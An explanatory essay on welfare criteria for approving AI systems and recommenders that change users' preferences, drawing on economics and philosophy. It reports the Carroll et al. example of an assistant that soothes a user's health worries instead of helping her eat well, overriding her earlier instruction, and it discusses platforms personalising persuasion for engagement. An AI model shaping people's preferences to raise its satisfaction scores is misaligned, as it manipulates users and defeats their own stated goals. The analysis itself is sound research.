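# Welfare criteria for approving AI systems that shape the preferences they serve

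## Why satisfaction is hard to use when a product changes what people want

A product team, a review board or sometimes a regulator decides whether to release a new version of a chatbot or a recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or goods a person sees. They usually base the decision on user satisfaction. If people who tried the new version rated it higher or came back more often, the company releases it. Anyone who decides this way is applying a welfare criterion, a rule for judging when one outcome is better than another for the people affected.

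Some of these products are preference-shaping systems, meaning that using them changes what people want, whether or not anyone intended it. Satisfaction with such a system may rise because it serves people's wants better, or because it has given them wants that are easier to serve. Economists have met the same difficulty with laws, markets and schools, and they call preferences endogenous when they depend on the policy, product or institution being evaluated. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that AI makes the difficulty worse, because a platform can learn which emotional states raise engagement (measured use, such as clicks or viewing time) and personalise its persuasion accordingly.

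*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented user, Alice. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about health raised satisfaction more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her when she made the request. The example is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a user can be satisfied with a result she once asked the system to prevent.

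### Preferences as a measure of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference belongs to a particular agent, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, and it compares two things, unlike simply liking X. On the preference-satisfaction standard, people are better off the more they get what they prefer.

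Part of the standard's appeal is that it respects people's own judgement. The economist John Harsanyi spoke of a "principle of preference autonomy". De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes him as saying that, in judging what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Officials who follow this principle need no theory of the good life and do not have to tell people they are wrong about their own.

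Preferences also seem easier to measure than happiness. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, notes that we know happiness by introspection, whereas choices are there for anyone to observe, and he gives this as one of two main reasons why economists moved from happiness to preferences. (The other was that they wanted to be rid of an outdated psychology of pleasure.)

Someone who doubts that welfare consists in getting what one prefers can still accept a weaker standard, which treats preferences as evidence of welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the stronger view because people often prefer things for other people's sake or out of false beliefs. They hold that preferences are good evidence of welfare when people care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well. The weaker standard does not solve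 the problem with user satisfaction, because a product that shapes its users' judgement may leave them less able to judge their interests well.

Researchers learn what people prefer either by asking them, which yields stated preferences, or by inferring it from their choices, which yields revealed preferences. In the simplest version of the second method, if a person picks X when Y is also available, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. Product teams use both methods. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day trial on a short-video platform, with 5.1% of the main traffic randomly allocated to the test. The researchers compared two versions on retention, watch time, likes, follows, comments and satisfaction questionnaires. The new version did better on both the behavioural measures and the questionnaires,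 which the researchers interpret as a sign of "sustained user value".

Using evidence of both what people choose and what they say protects against some mistakes. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) recounts a case at the search engine Bing, where poor results increased the number of queries per user because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. Reading the extra queries as a revealed preference for the worse search engine would have been a serious mistake, which a questionnaire would probably have caught. But if a product has changed what people want, it has changed both what they choose and what they say. The two measures will then agree whether or not the change was good.

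### Two apps and two sets of preferences

Suppose a company has a plain app and a personalising app, and somebody could score each app by what a typical user wants before using the personalising app (the earlier preferences) and by what that user wants afterwards (the later preferences). The numbers are invented.

| | Plain app | Personalising app |
|---|---|---|
| By the earlier preferences | 6 | 3 |
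| By the later preferences | 2 | 8 |

The personalising app loses by three points on users' earlier preferences but wins by six on their later ones. Under the preference-satisfaction standard, the company should give people what they prefer, so whether it should approve the app depends on which preferences it uses.

Now the company runs an A/B test, meaning that it assigns users at random to one version or the other and compares the results. Users of the plain app still have their earlier preferences and answer 6. Users of the personalising app have acquired the later ones and answer 8. The test reports a gain of two points, a figure that neither row of the table contains. It is a sum of two different things:

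8 − 6 = (3 − 6) + (8 − 3)

The first bracket is the new app's effect judged by users' earlier preferences, a loss of three points. The second is the five-point rise in their rating of the same app after their preferences changed. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the treatment then led them to answer by different standards.

Adding users makes the company more certain of the two-point gain. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the difference is about 0.42 with 100 users in each group and about 0.004 with a million in each. But the company still lacks the other two entries in the table, the 3 and the 2, because no user in either group supplies them. It could try to obtain them, for example by asking people beforehand what they would think of the personalising app, or by moving some of that app's users back to the plain one. Even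 if this worked perfectly and the company learned that the answers are minus three and plus six, it would still need a rule for choosing between them.

The A/B result can even contradict both rows of the table. If the personalising app made people more easily pleased by everything, so that the 2 in the table became a 9, the plain app would score higher by both the earlier preferences (6 against 3) and the later ones (9 against 8). The test would still favour the personalising app by 8 to 6. Conversely, a music app that trains the ear might be better by both sets of preferences but score lower in the test because its users have become harder to please.

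Subtracting 6 from 8 also may not mean anything. Comparing two numbers in the same row requires only that one set of preferences ranks both apps. Comparing across rows requires a common unit for two different sets of preferences, as comparing two people would. Harsanyi defines a person's satisfaction level as the degree to which his life, as it is and as he expects it to be, satisfies his present preferences, and he counts it as an advantage that past and future preferences drop out. This works well for one person at one moment, but an A/B test of a preference-shaping system compares people whose present preferences differ because of the test.

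Running the test for longer would fix the Bing problem, because those users wanted the same thing throughout and bad results would eventually have driven them to another search engine. With the two apps, however, a longer test gives users' preferences more time to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a retrospective judgement depends on its time horizon, so whoever sets the date of the questionnaire also determines which preferences users judge by.

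### What a changed answer may reflect

The example so far describes the move from 3 to 8 only as a change of preferences. An answer can rise in at least four ways, which have quite different implications for welfare.

A user's rating may change because the user has learned something. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Once he is told that A works and B does not, he will want A. He wanted to get well all along, so his later answer corrects his earlier one. If users of the personalising app went from 3 to 8 because they found that it finds things they had always been looking for, the 8 deserves more weight than the 3. This holds only if their new belief is true. An app that misleads people about its benefits could produce the same scores.

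Tastes can change too. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, mention someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. They think some of these changes are fundamental, meaning that people come to want something different without having learned anything about what they already wanted. If so, neither answer is a mistake, and nothing in the later preference gives it authority over the earlier one. Some philosophers doubt that fundamental changes occur and suspect that preferences change only because beliefs do. If they were right, one could in principle mark every later answer as better or worse informed than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives evidence against this view. Appetite varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, and it is hard to describe growing up as only learning facts.

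A third possibility is habit or dependence, where use today increases the desire to use tomorrow. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that paid people to use social media less for a while. The effects persisted after the payments ended, which suggests habit formation. When people could limit their own future screen time, use fell substantially, which suggests that they had been using more than they wanted to. A later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues on the same experiment, which included roughly 2,000 American adults, attributes about one third of social media use to digital addiction. If a product creates this kind of dependence, a high score may partly reflect relief at not going without it, and the 2 for the plain app may partly reflect withdrawal. A habit is not necessarily unwelcome, since people also form exercise habits and are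 glad of them. The limits are stronger evidence that this one is, because they are also revealed preferences and they conflict with the ones the same people reveal by scrolling.

Lastly, the user may be using the rating scale differently. Health researchers call this recalibration, a form of response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, although in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard and colleagues supposed that the participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic had changed. They proposed asking people after a course to rate their starting point again (the "then-test"), so that the before and after ratings use the same standard.

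*Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview studies, describes a study that compared cancer patients' responses on two dates. In 152 of 342 comparisons (44%), the patient had changed the group of people they were comparing themselves with. If a person's rating changes only because they are using the scale differently, their welfare has not changed, and the remedy is better measurement.

Random assignment does not cancel such shifts if one version causes more of them than the other. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* discusses a trial of antidepressants against psychotherapy with 155 patients, in which recalibration made the patients' improvement look smaller than it was. The psychotherapy patients showed more response shift than those on medication, so a plain comparison of scores probably understated the benefit of psychotherapy.

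Recalibration alone could not have produced the whole table of the two apps, because relabeling the scale keeps the things rated in the same order, and in the table the order reverses. But the company sees only the 6 and the 8, which are consistent with users who now call an 8 what they used to call a 3 and still prefer the plain app. Recalibration is also harder to separate from a change in taste than the word "scale" suggests. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the standard definition of response shift, which includes changes in how much the parts of a good life matter to a person and in what the person takes the thing rated to be. A company that corrected for all response shift would therefore remove some real changes in what people value.

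### The no-system baseline

Whether a system changed someone's preferences should be judged against the no-system baseline, which is what would have happened, including how preferences would have changed, had the system not been deployed. Comparing them with the person's starting preferences is wrong because people's wants change anyway. Carroll and colleagues formalize the baseline as a policy of inaction, under which the AI never does anything. They call the course that a person's evaluations would then take the "natural reward evolution". A system influences the person if it makes any possible course of those evaluations more or less likely than it would be under inaction.

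The baseline is harder to identify than to define. The group that keeps the plain app shows the baseline only if people would otherwise have used that app and the other group doesn't influence this one. On a social platform, the two groups talk to each other, so one can influence the other. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to identify in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to identify.

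The baseline has no special moral standing either. "Natural" is an awkward word for preferences already shaped by advertising, rival apps and other people's opinions, and Carroll and colleagues say that the natural course is not guaranteed to be "perfect". Much of the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot is to change the person using it. Refusing approval is also a choice, because it leaves people's preferences to other influences. It may still be correct, but it needs a stronger reason than "this system influences people", since every alternative does too.

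### Approving, rejecting and monitoring

Using a welfare criterion to approve a system requires grounds for thinking that people will be better off with the system than without it. Rejecting a system, as opposed to merely withholding approval, requires grounds for thinking that they will be worse off. A criterion may provide grounds for one decision but not the other. A rule that demands agreement between earlier and later preferences would withhold approval from the personalising app, but it would not show the app to be harmful, because the app is six points ahead by the later preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where no action is an improvement by every set of preferences that a person might come to have, the developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. They present this as an occasion for reflection, which seems right, since the criterion cannot settle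 the decision and further judgement is needed.

A measure that is too ambiguous to justify approving a system may still help detect problems after release. For instance, if more and more users start setting limits on their own use, this doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to review the system again. The company has to record what people wanted before the launch and keep a randomly chosen group without the system, or there will soon be no baseline for comparison.

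It also cannot fully replace a decision made before launch. If the company rejects the personalising app before launch, its users keep a plain app that they value at 6. If it launches the app and withdraws it a year later, they get the same plain app back, but their preferences have changed and they now value it at 2.

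## Judging by earlier preferences, later preferences or both

Economists were asking which tastes to judge by long before recommender systems existed. Harsanyi (1953) wrote an article on the subject, *Welfare economics of variable tastes*, when most of his colleagues left it alone. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman's reason for doing so, which was that economists trace the consequences of whatever wants people have, while psychologists explain where those wants come from. This division of labour works as long as the policy under evaluation doesn't change people's wants.

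Weckstein (1962), in *Welfare Criteria and Changing Tastes*, suspected that raising real income often doesn't increase welfare, because the policies that raise it also change tastes. He thought the usual income measures gave wildly implausible results when economists compared people in industrial and pre-industrial societies. He proposed making a person's welfare depend on both their real income and the income they aspire to.

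This creates a difficulty with products that lower people's aspirations. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, who also relate well-being to a moving aspiration level, discuss someone who suffers discrimination. The discrimination harms them directly, but it also gives them an "excuse" for apparent failures, which softens the effect of doing badly. On such a measure, a chatbot could raise its users' welfare by supplying them with excuses, without improving anything else in their lives. That might be kind if the excuses were true and nothing could be done, but measured welfare would rise just as much if the excuses were false.

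Herbert Gintis, who published *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences* in 1974, attacked the standard definition more directly. In passages that Albert and Hahnel quote, he says that economists call a person better off in one period if he would have chosen that position in the period before. This is the earlier-preference standard, which economists had adopted mostly without defending it. He remarks that such a person need not be happier, more secure "or even alive". Gintis also distinguishes between what people would choose now, what they would choose after trying everything on offer, and what they would like to prefer. Ordinary choices mix these together. For example, someone who pays for a language app may want the lessons or to become a person who enjoys French novels.

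Robert Pollak, whom Albert and Hahnel also quote, separates "conditional" from "unconditional" preferences. Conditional preferences rank what a person can choose now, taking circumstances such as past consumption as given. Unconditional preferences also rank those circumstances. In the two-app example, each row of the table is a conditional ranking, and comparing entries across rows requires an unconditional one. Pollak concludes that welfare analysis needs unconditional preferences but market behaviour reveals only conditional ones.

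### Requiring both to agree

A company that judges only by earlier preferences will keep the plain app. It would also have to turn down some products that teach people to enjoy things they now find dull. Judging only by later preferences can't help the company choose, because its decision determines what those preferences will be. Users will come to prefer the personalising app if the company launches it, and will go on wanting what they want now if it keeps the plain one, so either decision will turn out to be right by this standard.

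The both-standards test avoids choosing between them. Write E(x) for the value of x by the earlier preferences and L(x) for its value by the later ones. The test approves a change from y to x only if

E(x) ≥ E(y) and L(x) ≥ L(y), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

For the personalising app, the first condition fails (3 against 6) and the second holds (8 against 2). The plain app does no better, since it wins the first comparison and loses the second. So the test gives no verdict. It does have the advantage of needing no common scale, since it compares numbers only within a row. (The machine-learning version, unambiguous desirability, asks for agreement among more than two sets of preferences.)

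How often deadlock occurs depends partly on how preferences adapt. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, thinks that human preferences generally favour the status quo, meaning that people value their actual situation more highly than they would if they were used to something else. The two apps fit this pattern, and he doubts that anyone can compare such alternatives directly. If he is right about human preferences, the both-standards test needs only the earlier preferences. People who prefer something before they are used to it will prefer it even more afterwards, so checking their later preferences never turns an approval into a refusal.

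Once the company has launched the personalising app, withdrawing it also fails the test, because withdrawal would be an improvement by the earlier preferences but not by the later ones. A company that treats "no verdict" as "leave things alone" will therefore keep whichever app it already has.

### The dispute over advertising

Earlier and later preferences sometimes support the same verdict. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman used tastes before and after advertising as alternative standards, and found that firms can advertise too much by both.

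Suppose the firm sells x units at price p, each unit costs c to make, and it spends a on advertising. If it has chosen its advertising budget to maximise profit, a slight increase leaves profit unchanged:

(p − c)dx + x dp − da = 0

The three terms are the profit on extra sales, the extra revenue from a higher price on existing sales, and the cost of the extra advertising. Now add the customers' gains to the firm's, and value the goods by the tastes customers have after the existing advertising. The higher price on existing sales cancels out, because customers lose what the firm gains. The change in total welfare is

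dW = (p − c)dx − da = −x dp

So if more advertising raises the price, it lowers welfare even by the tastes that advertising has produced. On a million units, a one-cent rise causes a loss of $10,000. By the earlier tastes, the loss is larger if sales also rise, because customers with those tastes would have valued the extra units at less than p. By both standards, slightly less advertising would be better. The calculation concerns only a small change, so it does not show that the whole campaign was a mistake.

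The result is different for a free app, which has no price to raise. Users stay until another minute is worth nothing to them, so a little more persuasion to stay neither helps nor harms them by their current tastes, but the extra minutes are a loss by their earlier tastes. If the company has chosen the amount of persuasion that maximises its profit, a small reduction barely lowers that profit. The both-standards test therefore weakly favours less persuasion when only users and the company are counted, though larger cuts might well bring the deadlock back.

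In a 1979 comment, Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected to holding tastes fixed at all. Advertising may lead people to enjoy a product more, and a comparison that uses the same tastes throughout leaves out this benefit. If what matters is how satisfied people end up, it is unclear why either the earlier or the later tastes should be the standard. The objection has some force, but anyone who accepts it has to compare satisfaction across different tastes, which Dixit and Norman had avoided.

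In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy deny that advertising changes tastes. They build on *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, in which Stigler and Becker explain apparent changes of taste with preferences that stay the same. On that account, someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so they get more from later listening, but their underlying preference for appreciating music doesn't change. Becker and Murphy treat an advertisement as another good in a person's stable preferences. It makes the advertised product more valuable to the person, much as butter makes bread more valuable. People may also like or dislike the advertisement itself. If they dislike it, a broadcaster has to compensate them, for instance with free programmes.

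On this theory, the four numbers in the two-app table are the values of four packages, made up of each app with and without exposure to the personalising system's influence. One set of preferences ranks all four. The company is choosing between the personalising app with exposure, worth 8, and the plain app without, worth 6. The two-point gain in the A/B test would then be a real gain in welfare, provided users report their stable preferences on a constant scale.

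Becker and Murphy's approach is useful where people can choose their exposure. If well-informed users pay for a version of a chatbot that does not try to persuade them, that is evidence that they dislike the persuasion. If they pay extra for a coach who nags them, that is evidence that they value the nagging. But choices made after exposure bring back Pollak's problem, because they show only how people already influenced by the system rank the apps. It is also hard to imagine behaviour that would refute the theory, because any change in what a person chooses could reflect either a new taste or an old taste for a package that now includes persuasion. These two interpretations can imply opposite decisions about the same app.

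### Approving one update at a time

Von Weizsäcker's way round the deadlock is to compare steps along a path instead of comparing the endpoints. In his model, a list of numbers q summarises a person's tastes, and q depends on past consumption x:

dq/dt = Qx − αq

The matrix Q describes how consumption affects tastes, and α, a positive number in the simplest case, is the rate at which past influences fade. If consumption stays constant at x, tastes settle at Qx/α, and von Weizsäcker calls them "adapted" to x. He refuses to compare utilities at different values of q. But at any moment, the person can use their current tastes to compare what they have now with what they had just before.

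On an improving path, a person's situation is never worse than it was just before, judged by their tastes at the time, and the path ends with a definite improvement. Von Weizsäcker's "Improvement Axiom" assumes that a person who starts with tastes adapted to their situation prefers an improving path to staying put, even knowing that their tastes will change along the way. He regards this as a minimal meta-preference (a preference about how one's preferences may change).

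His theorem says when these local improvements add up to a consistent ranking. The crucial assumption is that no improving path leads back to where it started. He also needs, among other things, smooth changes in quantities, and long-run demand that depends on prices and not on where a person's tastes began. Given these assumptions, there is a function V such that

V(x) > V(y) exactly when an improving path leads from y to x,

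where the person's tastes are initially adapted to y. V also describes what the person will buy in the long run at given prices, once tastes have had time to adjust.

The assumption about circular paths matters a great deal when developers update a product often. For example, a chatbot could have three versions, a neutral assistant (A), a warm companion (B) and a demanding coach (C), and users' rankings of them could depend on which version they are used to.

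| Version users are used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A, neutral assistant | B, A, C |
| B, warm companion | C, B, A |
| C, demanding coach | A, C, B |

Suppose the users of version A of an AI system want more warmth, so they all approve version B. After a few months they find B too sweet and want to be pushed more, so they all approve version C. C wears them out, and they all approve a return to A. After three unanimously approved updates, the users have the same system and the same preferences they started with.

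The company would not have caught this by also checking later preferences. People who are used to B still rank it above A, people who are used to C still rank it above B, and people back on A rank it above C, so each update passes the both-standards test when the company compares it with the version it replaces.

Von Weizsäcker excludes such cycles by assumption, but he gives a reason for thinking that status-quo-favouring preferences would exclude them. Suppose there are three versions, and A's users prefer B, B's users prefer C and C's users prefer A. Suppose also that being used to a version never makes people rank it lower against another. Then if even B's users prefer C to B, everyone must. By the same reasoning, everyone must prefer B to A and A to C. Nobody can consistently hold all three preferences, so the cycle is impossible.

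The table breaks this condition because A's users rank B above C, but B's users rank C above B. Getting used to B has made it less attractive compared with C. This violation is visible only when all three versions are compared. Von Weizsäcker first states his condition for two alternatives at a time (if people used to A prefer B to A, people used to B must too), and every pair in the table satisfies that pairwise condition.

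A persuasive system could break the condition by boring people. Von Weizsäcker calls preferences "anti-adaptive" when familiarity makes people value what they have less, and notes that someone could lead such a person through a series of changes back to where they started. A company could also use today's version to advertise tomorrow's. Users' preferences would then depend on what the company promoted as well as what they had been using, but the model's equation for tastes doesn't include promotion. Habits can break a different assumption. If a heavy user and an occasional user of the same free app each keep their present habits permanently, long-run demand depends on where they began. Chatbot versions also come only in whole units, and von Weizsäcker says he cannot simply extend his theorem to such goods.

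Even without a cycle, an improving path may end in a bad outcome. Albert and Hahnel quote Pollak's example of a non-smoker who would refuse three packs of cigarettes a day but accept half a pack. Once used to that, he accepts a full pack, and so on up to three. Pollak was answering von Weizsäcker's 1971 paper, but the example applies equally to the 2005 version. Pollak thinks the smoker's willingness to take the small steps shows only that he doesn't understand how habits form, not that he is better off at the end.

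The same thing can happen with an app. Suppose users who are used to a level q of personalisation value level x at

U(x; q) = −(x − q − 1)²

so that they always like one notch more than they are used to. Someone at level 0 values staying there at −1, level 1 at 0 and level 3 at −4. They will accept a move to level 1 and refuse a move to level 3. But from level 1 they accept level 2, and from there they accept level 3. By then they value level 3 at −1 and their original level at −16. They never accept a step down, so no cycle occurs, and ranking by improving paths simply puts more personalisation above less. All three updates pass the both-standards test, yet the whole move from 0 to 3 produces the same deadlock as the two apps. A company that compares each release only with the last one can therefore reach a product it could not have approved in a single step. It should also compare each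 release with the original version, which is another use for the pre-launch record of preferences.

Pollak considered asking instead whether people would accept the change if they fully considered its effect on their future tastes. He doubted that this could be combined with a theory in which people do not foresee such effects. Albert and Hahnel think he gave up too easily, because welfare economics has always studied the choices of well-informed people. In their model, people know how today's activities will alter their character and therefore their later preferences, and choose the activities that give the greatest total satisfaction over a lifetime.

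Albert and Hahnel show that such people would deliberately come to want less of what they expect to be expensive and more of what they expect to be cheap. This weakens the usual case for a market or recommender whose supply closely matches demand, since customers may have adjusted their preferences to fit the supply. However, the model adds up satisfaction from different periods even though tastes change between them, so it requires the common scale that von Weizsäcker refused to assume.

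### Philosophers on changing selves

Derek Parfit asks in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether a desire someone has lost still gives them a reason to act. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, but he no longer does. Most people would say he has no reason to start writing poems. But many of the same people think it irrational to ignore a desire merely because it lies in the future, and Parfit asks why they should ignore one because it lies in the past.

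Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Someone who plans to have curry tomorrow usually wants it only if they still feel like curry then. The young Parfit wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. The distinction helps with Alice, the user who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, because she plainly meant the instruction to hold even if she changed her mind. Most preferences about apps are probably conditional, like the desire for curry. Before launch, a company could ask people which of their wishes it should respect even if they later felt differently, and give the earlier preferences more weight in those cases.

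Parfit's counterpart to Alice is a young Russian nobleman who intends to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Parfit thinks she might reasonably believe that the middle-aged man cannot release her from the promise. But the young man chose this arrangement knowing its purpose. Users of a plain app have normally made no such arrangement, so a company that used their earlier preferences to override their later ones would need some other justification.

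Krister Bykvist, in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), imagines someone who would prefer being single if they married and being married if they stayed single. This is the reverse of the two apps, where people prefer whichever one they have. He argues that your choice of a life should depend on the attitudes you would have to it while leading it, not on those you would have if you never led it. For the two apps, this excludes the 3 and the 2, which record what people think of an app they are not living with, and leaves 8 against 6. Becker and Murphy make the same comparison, though Bykvist accepts that preferences change.

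His principle seems right about imaginary preferences. The complaints that a never-married version of you would have made about marriage are an odd reason not to marry. But Alice actually held her earlier view of her unhealthy diet before the assistant changed her mind. A view that counted only people's attitudes to what they currently have would also let a company produce contentment by any means. Those who find that unacceptable need to give weight to the earlier preferences or object to the means.

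L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), questions whether people can assign a value based on their earlier preferences at all. You can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and they also change what you care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. If you cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like for you, you cannot value it on that basis. Paul suggests that you might still choose it to discover who you would become.

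A new feed ranking is not usually a transformative experience, but a year of daily conversation with a companion chatbot might be one for some people. In that case, the score of 3 they give the personalising app beforehand may be little better than a guess. Reports from existing users would help with ordinary ignorance but would not settle the matter, because those users have already been through the change that newcomers are trying to evaluate.

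### A weighted sum over selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide when a person's past, present and future selves disagree. The person should give each self a weight, multiply each self's utility for an option by its weight, and choose the option with the highest total (or the highest expected total, if the outcome is uncertain). He does not require the weights to be equal.

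Give the earlier self in the two-app example a weight of w and the later self 1 − w. The totals are

Plain app: 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w

Personalising app: 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

The personalising app wins if 8 − 5w is greater than 2 + 4w, that is, if w is below 2/3. With equal weights it wins by 5.5 to 4. Unlike the both-standards test, the sum gives an answer in every case except an exact tie, but that answer depends on w, and nobody in the A/B test has supplied its value.

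The result also depends on which selves are included. If the company keeps the plain app, the self with the later preferences never exists. Someone who agrees with Bykvist about never-led lives might leave out that self's 2, and then the plain app scores 6 whatever the weights. The personalising app then wins only if 8 − 5w exceeds 6, which requires w to be below 2/5. At equal weights, the plain app now wins instead.

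All of this assumes that the two selves' utilities share a scale. If a point on the later self's scale represents half as much welfare as a point on the earlier self's, the later values of 2 and 8 become 1 and 4, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If a later point represents twice as much, the threshold rises to 4/5. Neither change affects how either self ranks the apps, so the company cannot learn which scale to use from evidence about rankings.

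Adding a constant to all the later self's values does not affect the first calculation, because it raises both totals equally, but it can change the result of the second. If the personalising app has led people to score everything two points more generously, its corrected later value is 6 and its total is 6 − 3w, which is less than the plain app's 6 for any positive w. Recalibration in satisfaction questionnaires can therefore change which app scores higher, even for a company that has settled on its weights.

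One could impose a common scale by giving each self's best option a 1 and its worst a 0. With only two apps, whichever self has more weight then decides the result. The later self's six-point preference counts for no more than the earlier self's three-point one, although one may be much stronger than the other. Adding a third app that both selves dislike could also change the result by stretching the scale. Such an even-handed convention may be a tolerable way to settle a dispute, but it does not measure how much better off anyone is.

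The numbers may also be less exact than a formula suggests. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that economic models attribute precise attitudes to people whose real attitudes are often fuzzy. Suppose the earlier self prefers the plain app by between two and four points, and the later self prefers the personalising app by between five and seven. The threshold for w then lies anywhere from 5/9 to 7/9. With a weight of 0.4, the personalising app still wins across this whole range, but with 0.65 the evidence does not settle which app wins. The both-standards test is less vulnerable to this problem because small errors in the scores affect it only if they reverse a ranking.

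Pettigrew's theory is about someone making a choice in their own life, but a company has to choose for many people. Suppose half of its users would give their earlier selves a weight of 0.5 and the other half 0.8. By the original sum, the personalising app is 1.5 points better for the first group and 1.2 points worse for the second. It is 0.15 points better on average, so a company that goes by the average will launch it for everyone, although half of its users would reject it by their own weights. Offering both apps would avoid this, if people knew enough about the change to choose between them.

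On a social platform, even a free choice may not be enough. Someone may value the plain app at 6 because their friends use it, and it is worth less to them once most of those friends have moved to the new app. Von Weizsäcker's extension of his theory to many people requires every person to be on an improving path. He points out that it also assumes there is no envy, so each person must prefer their own small improvement to no change even if a neighbour gains far more. A feed that keeps people watching by showing them how well their neighbours are doing would make that assumption somewhat less plausible.

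## Filtering preferences by information or by how they were formed

A company that weighs earlier preferences against later ones counts both without filtering them, but perhaps not all of them deserve to count. Users who score the personalising app at 3 beforehand may not know what it does, and the app may have persuaded them to score it at 8 afterwards. A review board could discount preferences that depend on ignorance or muddled thinking, or that were formed in an objectionable way.

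### What a well-informed person would want

An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt describes a procedure for identifying such preferences, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Someone who drinks too much might picture tomorrow's headache each time he reaches for the bottle. Nobody may praise or scold him, because Brandt wants only the facts to influence his desires. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would fade. Brandt accepts that desires too deeply ingrained for any facts to change therefore count as rational. This makes his definition awkward for judging preference-shaping systems, since a system could make a desire rational by instilling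 it firmly enough.

Harsanyi qualified his principle of preference autonomy in a similar way. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he says that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. By this definition, Ron, who asks for the wrong medicine for his pneumonia, truly prefers the right one.

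A fully informed person may not want things that would benefit someone less informed. Somebody who knows everything about Paris has no use for a guidebook, for example, but you might still be better off with one. Peter Railton, in "Facts and Values" (1986), therefore asks what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. His best-known example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

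These accounts work well when a user is wrong about an ordinary fact. If people like an assistant's restaurant recommendations only because they don't know that the restaurants paid to be recommended, the company should give that preference little weight. The accounts work less well when the relevant facts include what it is like to live a certain way.

In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel considers how an advisor could know what very different lives are like. Reading descriptions may not be enough, so she might have to live each life in turn. But each life would then affect how she experiences the next, and she couldn't live some lives while remembering the others. One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. The advisor might forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the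 end, but her verdict could then depend on the character she has when the memories return. A person may therefore have several fully informed selves who disagree. Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), adds that someone able to take in all those lives would be very unlike you, so it is unclear why her advice should have any authority over you.

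The two apps raise the same difficulty on a small scale. An advisor who learns about the personalising app by using it for a year will end up with the later preferences and score it 8, against 2 for the other app. An advisor who learns about it from thorough reports will keep the earlier preferences and score it 3, against 6 for the other. They can disagree in this way without either having any facts wrong.

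Defenders of informed preferences can reply that an advisor rarely needs so much information. Lonnie's advisor doesn't have to live as an Amish farmer to know about milk. They can also require all of a person's well-informed selves to agree, and accept that sometimes there will be no verdict. This is the both-standards test with the factual mistakes removed. It would resolve conflicts caused by mistakes, but it would still give no verdict between the two apps if users' tastes had really changed. Brandt himself thought that changing desires made desire satisfaction unworkable as a measure of welfare, and he turned to happiness instead. In his example, a six-year-old decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride, but few people would think he has to go when he turns fifty.

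### Leaving out unreliable choices

A company can't observe what each user would choose if fully informed. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a criterion that needs only people's actual choices. They describe each choice by the options available and by an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting, such as the default or the time of day, that may affect what people choose but that the evaluator doesn't count as part of what they get. The evaluator first excludes choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Option x then ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available in any of the remaining choices.

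They prove that this ranking can't contain a cycle, however erratic the choices are. In the example of the three chatbot versions, users approved every update and ended up back where they started. But for each pair of versions, people used to different versions disagree about which of the pair is better. No version therefore ranks above any other, which leaves no rankings to form a cycle.

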